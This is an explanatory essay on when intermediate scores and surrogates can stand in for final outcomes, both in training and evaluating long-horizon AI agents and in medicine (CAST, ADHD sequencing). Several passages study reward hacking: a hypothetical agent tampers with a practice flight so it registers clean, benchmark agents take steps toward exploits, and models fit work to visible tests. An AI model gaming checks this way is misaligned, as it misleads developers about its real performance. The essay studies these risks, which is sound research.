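# Using intermediate outcomes to evaluate and train long-horizon AI agents

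## The problem of judging a long task before it ends

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads some input, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses what to do next. On a long task it may repeat this loop hundreds of times over several hours. The people who build and test agents care about how the task turns out, but they need a complete run to get each result. So they also score the work along the way, by checking whether the agent has reached a milestone or by asking a second model whether the last action looked sensible. Doctors and economists have long done something similar with treatments and programs whose effects take years to appear. The difficulty in each field is knowing when an early score can be used in place of the final result.

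### One score after eight hours

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, one of which is to design an electric aircraft. The agent gets a brief, a working starting design, a parts catalog and the autopilot's code. For up to eight hours, it can measure parts with a limited set of bench tools, write its own physics models and fly a few practice flights. It cannot run the simulator that will grade its design. After the agent submits, that simulator flies the aircraft in 34 conditions the agent has never seen and produces a single score. Fourteen models made eight attempts each, and one of the 112 attempts reached the top of the scale.

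Scores like this are scarce because they are expensive. Averaged over all 26 tasks, an attempt by Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, cost $105 and used 211 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). An attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $235. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 20 software projects that ran for up to ten hours, and reports that a single run can cost hundreds of dollars and a full comparison of systems tens of thousands. It warns that one or two runs are too few to tell similar systems apart. Even the 100 pass-or-fail runs it gave each system can be too few. If one system passes 30% of the time and another 25%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself.

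A single score for a whole run also makes it hard to tell which actions to credit or blame. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changes to the outside world mattered: the agent renamed an account, and it sent a message to the wrong person. A bad score for the whole run penalizes the harmless actions too. The paper therefore defines a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions, regardless of the number of steps. In the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. Their final score penalizes the hours of good work as much as the late changes that spoiled it.

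### Two uses for a step judgment

The *final outcome* is the result people care about, observed when the task or treatment ends. An *intermediate outcome* is anything measured before then. A *step judgment* is a score that a person, a program or a model gives to a single action or a short stretch of work. A *surrogate*, a word from medicine, is an intermediate outcome used in place of the final outcome to judge a treatment or an action.

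Developers use step judgments to evaluate agents. A pass/fail score is the same for an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails after completing nine-tenths of the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for this and grades subtasks instead.

Developers also use final outcomes to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions that earned high scores more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times and credits each run with its outcome minus the group's average. If three of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.375, so every action in a successful run gets a credit of +0.625 and every action in a failed run gets −0.375, regardless of what that action did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning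 credit, estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse for a 100-turn task than for a single-turn problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the sparse final reward a fundamental bottleneck for training agents this way. One remedy is to grade each step, as people can grade a mathematical solution line by line.

A developer can use the same score to evaluate an agent and to train it, but training requires a much more reliable score. Evaluation leaves the agent unchanged, while training changes it to raise the score, so the agent can learn to exploit any gap between the score and the real goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found researchers turning to step-level scores for both evaluation and training as tasks get longer. It also points out that if the training and evaluation scores rest on the same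 mistaken idea of progress, the agent will learn the mistake and still do well on the evaluation.

### Values and advantages in symbols

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations *o* and actions *a* from the start of a task to its end:

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)

The *history* h at any point is the trajectory up to and including the latest observation. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action given the history. For a language model, it is a set of probabilities, where π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. R(τ) is the final outcome, which might be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or the aircraft's score.

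To judge an action, one has to say what happens after it. The *continuation policy* is the policy that the agent follows from then on. Often this is just π again, though it need not be. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected final outcome if the agent takes that action now and follows the stated continuation policy afterwards:

Q(h, a) = E[ R(τ) | history h, action a, then the continuation policy ]

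The *value* of a history is the policy's own average over the actions it might take there, and the *advantage* of an action is how far its Q-value lies above or below that average:

V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Q(h, a)

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The advantages of the actions available at any one point sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so an action is good or bad only in comparison with the alternatives. An action's Q-value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, choosing a very light wing may be an excellent move if the agent goes on to check the wing's strength, but a disastrous one if it doesn't. Zhang stresses that anyone who changes the comparison action or the continuation policy is asking a different question and may well get a different answer.

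### Two actions and a milestone

Suppose that halfway through the aircraft task the agent can take action A, which tunes the current design until it flies well in practice flights, or action B, which reworks the airframe. A milestone, a clean practice flight, comes soon afterwards. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the milestone | 70% | 50% |
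| Final success if the agent reaches it | 60% | 80% |
| Final success if the agent misses it | 10% | 50% |
| Final success overall | 45% | 65% |

The bottom row gives the two Q-values, which are calculated from the other rows. The Q-value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 for action A and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 for action B. If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the value of the history is 0.55, so A has an advantage of −0.10 and B has an advantage of +0.10.

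A developer who has only the logs and favors whichever action reaches the milestone more often will pick A, which makes final success 20 points lower. The milestone looks like a good measure in the logs because, after either action, runs that reach it succeed more often than runs that miss it. With both actions pooled, the success rates are 68% for runs that reach it and 35% for runs that miss it.

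Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment looks beneficial on the surrogate but harms the primary outcome (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). When the surrogate is something that one either reaches or misses, like this milestone, it follows from arithmetic that three conditions together rule out the paradox. The treatment must raise the surrogate, a higher surrogate must go with a better outcome, and treated people must do no worse than untreated people *with the same surrogate value*. If action A is the treatment and B is the comparison, the example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because A does worse than B both among runs that reach the milestone (60% against 80%) and among runs that miss it (10% against 50%). Much of B's benefit to the aircraft is therefore not reflected in the practice flight.

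### Predicting, ranking and surviving training

Calling a measure "good" can mean any of three things. The first is that it predicts the outcome, so runs that score well tend to end well. The second is that it ranks actions correctly: if action a has a higher expected score than action b, then Q(h, a) is higher than Q(h, b). The third, and most demanding, is that it still ranks actions correctly after developers train the agent to raise it. The milestone predicts the outcome but doesn't rank actions correctly.

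Real surrogates fail in the same way. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those in whom pathologists then find no remaining cancer have relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so this response is a strong predictor for individual patients. But across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the response explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on later events. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whichever treatment they receive. Similarly, an agent given an easy task will tend both to reach the milestone and to succeed, which is little evidence of which action it should have taken.

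Conversely, a measure can get the level wrong but the order roughly right. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could make the comparison, finished work scored 18 points higher on cases the agents could see than on hidden ones. Even so, picking the best of eight attempts by visible score captured about half of the improvement a perfect choice would have brought, and 83% of it in aircraft design. A ranking of whole attempts like this one is easier to check than a ranking of single actions. The visible score was a poor guide where a model had fitted its work to the visible cases. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on the visible parts in two tasks that involved reconstructing machine parts, but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. On those two tasks and a third like them, its attempt with the highest visible score did no better on the hidden parts than one picked at random.

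If training rewards the agent in the example only for reaching the milestone, the agent will drift from an even mix towards always choosing A. The milestone rate then rises from 60% to 70%, while final success falls from 55% to 45%. A developer who tracks only the milestone will see this as progress.

A measure that ranks A and B correctly today may fail once the agent is trained on it. Suppose the agent almost never takes a third action, C, such as tampering with the practice flight so that it always registers as clean. Comparing A with B would not reveal the problem, but training on the measure could make C the action the agent takes most often. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score through behavior the designers did not want. Desai and colleagues found that agents took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, although none of the exploits they identified earned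 a reward. Cole and colleagues speculate that training on visible tests may explain why some models fit their work to the cases they can see, but they have not tested the idea.

The continuation policy can also change. Suppose further training teaches the agent to make better use of a clean practice flight after action A, so that success in that situation rises from 60% to 90%, and nothing else changes. Action A now ends in success 66% of the time, one percentage point more often than B. A step judgment that favored B was correct before this training but is now wrong. The milestone now favors the better action, but only by luck. Buyse and colleagues report a possible medical example. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened was an excellent surrogate for survival when doctors had few drugs to offer afterwards. Across 10 trials, treatment effects on the time to worsening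 explained 98% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that a growing choice of later treatments can weaken a surrogate in this way.

### Why trials matter here

To measure the Q-values in the example directly, a developer could save a copy of the agent and its environment at the decision point, take action A from one copy and action B from another, let the same policy finish the task from each, and repeat. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values, provided that each copy restores everything that affects the result. With 100 continuations of each action, a 20-point difference is about three standard errors, which is large enough to be fairly confident that the difference is real. But if each continuation costs half of a $105 attempt,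 comparing the two actions at this one decision point costs about $10,500.

Existing logs take far less effort to use, but they can lead to wrong conclusions that more data will not correct. Zhang gives a small example in which a hidden feature of the environment decides which of two actions the agent takes, and every run succeeds. The first action might have worked everywhere and the second only where the agent used it, or the reverse might be true. The logs would be identical in both cases, so they cannot even show which action is better.

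Trials in medicine and economics remove this ambiguity through random assignment. Researchers assign a treatment by chance, record the early measure, wait for the final outcome and compare the treatment's effects on the two. In one heart drug trial, those effects led to opposite conclusions about the drug. Some trials randomize the same people again at later decision points, which helps separate the effect of a first treatment from the effect of whatever follows it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes AI agents as a sequence of actions with intermediate results and a final outcome. It calls for more research on how changing a single component, such as a tool or a rule for selecting actions, affects that outcome.

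## A heart drug trial in which the intermediate measure misled

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which one of the lower chambers contracts too soon. Cardiologists wanted to stop these beats because they can set off ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Survivors who have more of the beats also die at about four times the usual rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. By the 1980s doctors had drugs, among them encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the beats very effectively. Earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they saved lives, but their effect on the beats suggested that they would.

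Regulators accepted a reduction in extra beats as a measure of benefit before anyone had tested whether it prevented deaths. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) retells a history of the episode by the philosopher Bennett Holman, which Leefmann assumes is correct. By Holman's account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference on whether approval trials should count deaths or whether fewer extra beats would be enough. Most of the speakers favored measuring extra beats, which was cheaper. The FDA agreed, although several of its own people acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were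 taking one of the two drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

### Patients chosen because the drug worked

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Each first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients met this threshold. The final analysis of encainide and flecainide covered 1,498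 patients, 755 on one of the drugs and 743 on placebo.

This design favored the surrogate because everyone in the drug group had already shown the desired intermediate outcome, suppression of the beats. A bad result therefore could not mean that the drugs had failed to suppress them.

It also shows how misleading an ordinary comparison of patients would have been. *Events in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) compares 942 patients on placebo with 318 who survived the test phase but did not enter the main trial. Of the placebo patients, 4% died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 8.5% of the others. The placebo patients had responded to a drug in the test phase but were no longer taking it, so the drug cannot explain why they did better. They were probably healthier to begin with. A doctor comparing patients who responded to a drug with those who didn't might have seen a similar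 gap and credited the drug.

### The result

The investigators expected a benefit. They planned for 4,400 patients and chose a one-tailed statistical test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The independent board monitoring the data asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the board saw the first figures, with the groups labeled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board judged 22 deaths too few to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. By April 1989 its members knew which group was on the drugs, and they stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. At that point 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). Total mortality was 2.5 times as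 high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Patients had been in the trial for an average of 10 months, and only 15% of the expected events had occurred.

Including late reports, there were 63 deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of those in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Other heart problems also caused more in the drug group, 17 against 5.

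There were too few events to judge moricizine, so the investigators continued the trial with it as the only active drug and fixed a weakness in the design. In the original trial, every patient took an active drug during the test phase, which left no comparison group for deaths in those weeks. In the new version, the investigators randomized patients to moricizine or placebo for the first two weeks as well. DeMets and Friedman report 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in those two weeks. Such deaths are missed when a trial includes only those that occur after patients have responded to the drug.

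### How far the result reaches

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the result but argue that doctors have applied it too broadly. Nearly four-fifths of the patients entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack. Only about a fifth had normal or near-normal pumping function, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen blocked arteries. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart. In tissue short of blood, this can let the signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. Patients with old, stable or well-treated heart disease may be at much lower risk of this.

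The later evidence is mixed. Among 348 patients at the Mayo Clinic who took flecainide for at least a year, ten-year survival was similar with and without coronary disease. But because patients had to have taken the drug for a year, the study left out anyone who died in the first weeks, which is when moricizine caused harm. In a larger cohort at Emory University, patients with obstructed arteries did markedly worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on sotalol (hazard ratio 3.80). Karakasis and colleagues think the favorable studies justify new trials but not yet a change in practice.

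### Prentice's criterion and the side route

In 1989, the year the board stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal test of what a surrogate must do. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. Prentice's central criterion is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

A treatment's effect on a surrogate is enough to judge its effect on the final outcome if two conditions hold. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must add no information about the outcome.

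The criterion fails when the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the intermediate measure. The numbers below are invented, but they use the fourfold difference in death rates and give totals close to the trial's.

| | Placebo | Drug that works only by suppressing beats | Drug with a harmful side route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Deaths among patients with few extra beats | 1% | 1% | 8% |
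| Deaths among patients with many | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Deaths overall | 3.4% | 1.3% | 8.3% |

The middle column shows what cardiologists had hoped for. It satisfies Prentice's criterion, because a patient with few extra beats has a 1% risk with or without the drug. In the last column, the drug also adds 7 percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, by some route other than the extra beats. A patient with few extra beats now has an 8% risk with the drug and a 1% risk without it. The drug still suppresses extra beats just as well, and patients in the drug group who have few of them still do better than those who have many.

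The criterion can fail even without a side route if a hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) point out in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. Suppose that damage to the heart causes both extra beats and death. A patient on placebo with few extra beats probably has a healthy heart, while a patient on the drug with equally few may have a damaged heart whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. Their risks of death differ even if the drug has no effect on survival. Economists have tried to make the criterion more plausible by combining many early measures into one prediction.

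### When the paradox can occur

CAST is a real case of the surrogate paradox. The three conditions that rule the paradox out for a yes-or-no milestone also have a general form, which *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives for surrogates with many possible values. Let S¹ and Y¹ be the surrogate and outcome that a person would have with the treatment, and S⁰ and Y⁰ those without it, where higher values are better. The conditions are:

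1. P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) rises with s, so a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.
2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s, so the treatment improves the surrogate.
3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s, so treated people do no worse than untreated people with the same surrogate value.

The proof is short. Write g(s) for the probability in the first condition. Then

P(Y¹ > y) ≥ E[g(S¹)] ≥ E[g(S⁰)] = P(Y⁰ > y)

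The first step uses condition 3. The second uses conditions 1 and 2, since moving people to higher surrogate values raises the average of a function that rises with the surrogate. In the table, the drug with the side route meets conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3, which is also the one that nobody can check for a new drug without waiting for the final outcomes.

A surrogate can mislead even when it really causes the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that a treatment can raise the surrogate on average, and the surrogate can raise the outcome on average, while the treatment lowers the outcome. This can happen when the treatment raises the surrogate mainly in people whose outcome barely depends on it. Bibaut and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, describe a change to a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among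 subscribers who were never likely to cancel but slightly reduces it among those about to leave. Total viewing and cancellations both rise. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele has therefore proposed three questions to ask of any surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. They are whether the treatment could do harm by another route, whether a common cause could explain the association between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment could change the surrogate in different people from those in whom it matters. Answering them requires judgment about how the treatment works.

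### Comparing patients and comparing trials

The fourfold difference in death rates that made extra beats look like a good surrogate is an *individual-level* association: patients with a better surrogate value have better outcomes. A *trial-level* association concerns treatments. For each of several randomized trials, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the final outcome, βᵢ, and fit a line through the pairs:

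βᵢ = c + d αᵢ + error

If the points lie close to the line, treatments that did more for the surrogate also did more for the outcome, and researchers can use the line to predict βᵢ for a new trial in which they know only αᵢ. People adopt surrogates to make this prediction. An individual-level association can arise with no treatment involved, because it compares sicker people with healthier ones. Random assignment makes the two groups in each trial alike on average, so αᵢ and βᵢ both measure what the treatment did. In breast cancer, early response was associated with the outcome in individual patients, but treatments' effects on early response did not reliably predict their effects on the outcome.

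The line can still give a wrong prediction for a drug that works differently from the earlier ones. Buyse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of side effect. If a drug carries a risk of death unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. If the risk grows in proportion to the benefit the drug produces through the surrogate, the two can cancel out, and improving the surrogate further may not lengthen survival.

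### In defense of surrogates

A surrogate can be sound even when a trial shows a significant effect on it and none on deaths. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, 2026) reports simulated trials of cancer screening in which the number of cancers found at an advanced stage was a perfect surrogate, because screening reduced deaths only by catching cancers earlier. The trials detected the effect on stage 76% of the time but the effect on deaths only 37% of the time, because deaths are rarer. So at least 39% of the trials found a significant effect on stage but not on deaths. A large British trial of ovarian cancer screening had this pattern, and people often cite it as proof that stage is a poor surrogate. The argument doesn't justify using the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate, because deaths in CAST rose significantly.

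The same simulations are evidence against relying on trial-level correlations alone. With the perfect surrogate, the correlation between effects on stage and effects on deaths averaged 0.61. When Sasieni and colleagues simulated a useless surrogate, in which screening moved cancers to an earlier stage without making them less deadly, the correlation was still 0.41. If one group in a trial happens to have fewer people with aggressive cancers, it will have both fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths, regardless of what screening does. The fitted line was more informative than the correlation. For a 15% reduction in advanced cancers, the upper confidence limit on relative mortality averaged 0.93 with the perfect surrogate and 1.03 with the useless one, where 1 means no change.

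Even a line that fits well across trials needs causal reasoning to support it. Sasieni and colleagues imagine several trials in which deaths fall in proportion to the share of people who attend screening, so attendance looks like an excellent surrogate. In a new trial, attendance is high, but the clinics are overwhelmed and patients with positive results wait months for a diagnosis, so screening saves nobody. The first step, attending screening, is the same as before, but the continuation policy, the care that follows, has changed. They recommend checking each causal link separately, for example whether cancers that the test can detect are deadlier than others at the same stage.

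Blood pressure is a much better supported surrogate. Several kinds of drug lower it by quite different mechanisms and have reduced strokes in trials, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the peculiarities of one drug. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, a placebo-controlled trial, patients had 2.71 strokes or coronary events per 100 person-years on placebo and 1.87 on treatment, which means treating about 120 people for a year to prevent one event. An equally serious side effect in one patient out of 120 each year would cancel that benefit, and a blood pressure reading wouldn't reveal it. Good evidence for the surrogate reduces the need to count strokes in every new trial, but researchers still have to look for other harms.

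### What regulators and journals ask for now

Decision makers often accept surrogates on much weaker evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed 47 cancer drug appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. Eighteen of the appraisals used a total of 37 surrogates, usually because survival data were not yet mature. The supporting evidence came from randomized trials for 11 surrogates, observational studies for 7, and clinical opinion for 12. The other 7 had no supporting evidence.

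The appraisals reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6 of the 37 surrogates, and 3 of those came from a single appraisal of a lung cancer drug. They quantified how an effect on the surrogate would translate into an effect on the final outcome in just 2 cases. For instance, one company expected 5 more months without progression to add 8.7 months of life. NICE recommended 17 of the 18 treatments, two of them only through a special cancer drugs fund. NICE also weighs other evidence, so these decisions weren't necessarily wrong, but for most of the surrogates the appraisals didn't show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate leads to an effect on the final outcome.

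Two checklists from 2024 are meant to make the gap visible. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, adapt nine items of an existing checklist for trial plans. Their companion paper, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), adapts nine items for finished reports and adds two. They cite estimates that roughly a fifth to three-quarters of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Under the checklists, investigators should disclose that they used a surrogate, and are encouraged to collect the final outcome too, even in a trial too small to give a conclusive result on it. The checklists don't specify which methods of validation are good enough. Manyara and colleagues could not find a good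 published example for one item on finished reports, which is telling participants that the trial relied on a surrogate, so they adapted a passage from a published trial protocol.

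## A trial of treatment order for children with ADHD

Patients in CAST's main trial stayed on one treatment, so the question was whether reducing extra heartbeats would also reduce deaths. In much of medicine, however, a doctor tries a treatment, checks on the patient after a few weeks, and then continues it, raises the dose or adds another treatment. The early result then affects the final outcome, because the doctor uses it to choose what the patient gets next. In a trial of children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a low dose of medication was enough for more children than a low dose of behavioral treatment. Yet by the end of the school year, the children who had started with behavioral treatment were breaking fewer classroom rules.

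### Rules for choosing the next treatment

Medical statisticians call a policy with one rule for each treatment decision a *dynamic treatment regime*. For example, one regime is to start with behavioral treatment and add medication only if the child is still struggling after eight weeks. The intermediate outcome that determines the next treatment, here whether the child is still struggling, is called a *tailoring variable*.

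Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Design and Primary Data Analysis Methods for Comparing Adaptive Interventions*, point out that a tailoring variable is useful only if it changes which treatment is best, not just how well a treatment works. If intensive therapy beats mild therapy for both men and women, but by more for women, everyone should get intensive therapy, and the doctor doesn't need to know a patient's sex to choose it.

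A surrogate has to meet a different requirement. A child's poor response to medication may be a good reason to change that child's treatment, even if response rates are a bad way to decide whether to start with medication or behavioral treatment.

### Randomizing at each decision

Lavori and Dawson (2000), in *A design for testing clinical strategies*, proposed randomizing each patient's treatment repeatedly, with odds that depend on how the patient has responded so far. They hoped this would resemble ordinary care and reduce dropout. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, built on their work and set out the design now known as the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART. A developer can similarly randomize an AI agent's steps partway through a run.

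*Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a SMART of treatment order. The trial enrolled 152 children aged 5 to 12, and the analysis included the 146 who completed it.

The children were first randomized at the start of the school year. In one group, parents attended eight weekly training sessions, and staff helped each child's teacher set up a daily report card, which the parents used to reward the child at home. Children in the other group took a low dose of long-acting methylphenidate, a stimulant, to cover school hours only.

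After eight weeks, and every month after that, the researchers checked whether each child needed more treatment. At school, a child generally qualified only if the teacher reported that the child was still impaired and the child was meeting fewer than 75% of their individual behavior goals. Two clinicians who did not know which treatment the child had started with had to agree.

Only children who needed more treatment were randomized a second time. Half received a stronger version of their first treatment, and half kept their first treatment and added the other. The other children stayed on their first treatment, but any who later got worse were randomized then. The researchers made these decisions separately for home and school.

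The design contains four regimes: two possible starts, each with two possible rules for children who need more. A child who does well on behavioral treatment all year counts as evidence for both regimes that start with it, since the two give that child identical care. A child who needs more treatment follows only one of them. To estimate a regime's average outcome, Murphy gives each participant i the weight

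Wᵢ = Πⱼ 1{treatment at decision j is the one the regime prescribes} / pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability with which the trial assigned that treatment, and then takes the weighted average Σ WᵢYᵢ / Σ Wᵢ. Children randomized once have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and children randomized twice a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. Without the weights, children who needed more treatment would count too little, because the second coin toss sent half of them to a different regime.

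### Early response favored medication, but the endpoint did not

By the end of the year, 67% of the children who started with behavioral treatment had needed more treatment at school, compared with 47% of those who started with medication. These totals cover the whole year, so they don't show how the groups compared at week 8, but the groups also differed significantly in how long children went before needing more treatment. At home the groups differed little, with 82% needing more after behavioral treatment and 88% after medication.

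The main final outcome was the number of classroom rules a child broke per hour, which independent observers counted in a 40-minute visit near the end of the year. Children who started with behavioral treatment averaged 8.4, about a third fewer than the 12.6 among those who started with medication (p < 0.01). The children who started with behavioral treatment were also sent out of class for discipline about half as often, though the evidence for this difference was weaker (p < 0.10). Teachers' and parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms were almost identical in the two groups.

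So the early response and the main endpoint favored different first treatments. The results for the four regimes were:

| Regime | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral, then more behavioral if needed | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioral, then add medication if needed | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication, then a higher dose if needed | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication, then add behavioral if needed | 14.3 | 5.5 |

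Pelham and colleagues call the second regime the best of the four because it did well on most measures, including parents' ratings of defiance, but the first regime did slightly better on their primary outcome (p = 0.054). The strongest evidence for starting with behavioral treatment comes from rule violations, since both regimes that start with it averaged fewer violations than both that start with medication. For disciplinary events, which starting treatment does better depends on the treatment that follows.

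Teachers' ratings show how starting with the treatment that has the worse response rate can lead to better final outcomes. Pelham and colleagues counted a child as back in the normal range if the teacher's average rating of ADHD and defiance symptoms was 1 or less on a scale from 0 to 3.

| | Behavioral first | Medication first |
|---|---|---|
| Needed nothing more at school | 33% | 53% |
| Normal range, if nothing more was needed | 92% | 84% |
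| Normal range, if given more of the same | 61% | 63% |
| Normal range, if given the other treatment too | 80% | 38% |
| Normal range overall | 78% | 69% |

The table has the same structure as the invented aircraft example, with "needed nothing more" as the milestone. Children who start with medication reach the milestone more often, but those who miss it do worse afterwards, particularly if their next treatment is behavioral. Combining the rows gives a rough figure for each regime. If children who miss the milestone get more of the same treatment, medication first is slightly ahead, by 74% to 71%. If they get the other treatment as well, behavioral first is far ahead, by 84% to 62%. The value of the first treatment therefore depends heavily on the continuation policy. The groups are small, and Pelham and colleagues describe the overall figures of 78% and 69% as similar, so the table is better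 evidence of how a reversal can happen than of its size.

Another reason to distrust the response rate as a score is that children who failed the check received additional treatment. The group that failed more often therefore received more of it, which may explain some of that group's advantage at the end of the year.

### Parents who skipped the training

Pelham and colleagues suspect that order mattered because it affected whether parents attended training. Among families who started with behavioral treatment, parents attended six of the eight group sessions on average, and 69% attended enough to count as an adequate dose. Among the 35 families assigned to parent training after medication, 60% attended no sessions at all and 11% got an adequate dose.

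| | Training first | Training added after medication |
|---|---|---|
| Average sessions attended, out of 8 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Adequate dose of training | 69% | 11% |
| At least one later booster session | 31% | 11% |

For most of these families, the "add behavioral treatment" option brought little extra treatment at home, although staff still held the required meetings with teachers and set up the report cards. Pelham and colleagues offer two explanations. Parents who begin with a daily pill may be reluctant to take on something that needs much more time and effort. Or parents who begin with training may be more motivated because they haven't yet been through weeks of trouble at school without any new ways to handle it.

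Some parents also resisted the reverse order. When medication was the added treatment, 21% of parents declined to start it, and by the end of the year 24% of the children were taking none at school. Those who did take it were on lower doses (0.21 mg per kg) than children who had started with medication and then had their dose raised (0.28 mg per kg).

The attendance gap is large, but it doesn't come from a clean randomized comparison. The first column covers everyone who started with behavioral treatment, while the second covers only families whose child had already done poorly on medication. Those families might have attended less anyway. The trial also didn't randomize attendance, so it can't establish how much of the difference in classroom behavior attendance explains.

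### How separate trials can pick the wrong start

Suppose researchers had run two ordinary trials instead. The first compares low doses of medication and behavioral treatment, and finds that fewer children need more treatment after starting with medication. The second recruits children for whom medication wasn't enough and compares a higher dose with added behavioral treatment. In Pelham and colleagues' data, the higher dose did better in this group on nearly every measure, although none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. From these two results, the researchers would recommend medication followed by more medication. Children on that regime averaged 12.7 rule violations an hour, against 7.2 for those given behavioral treatment followed by more of it.

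Waiting for the final outcome in the first trial would not be enough to fix this. A trial of first treatments usually leaves the later care to whatever is standard. Call that standard second treatment b₂. Murphy shows that such a trial looks for the first treatment a₁ that maximizes

E[ Y | a₁, then b₂ ]

whereas the best start for a regime maximizes

E[ max over a₂ of E( Y | S₂, a₁, a₂ ) | a₁ ]

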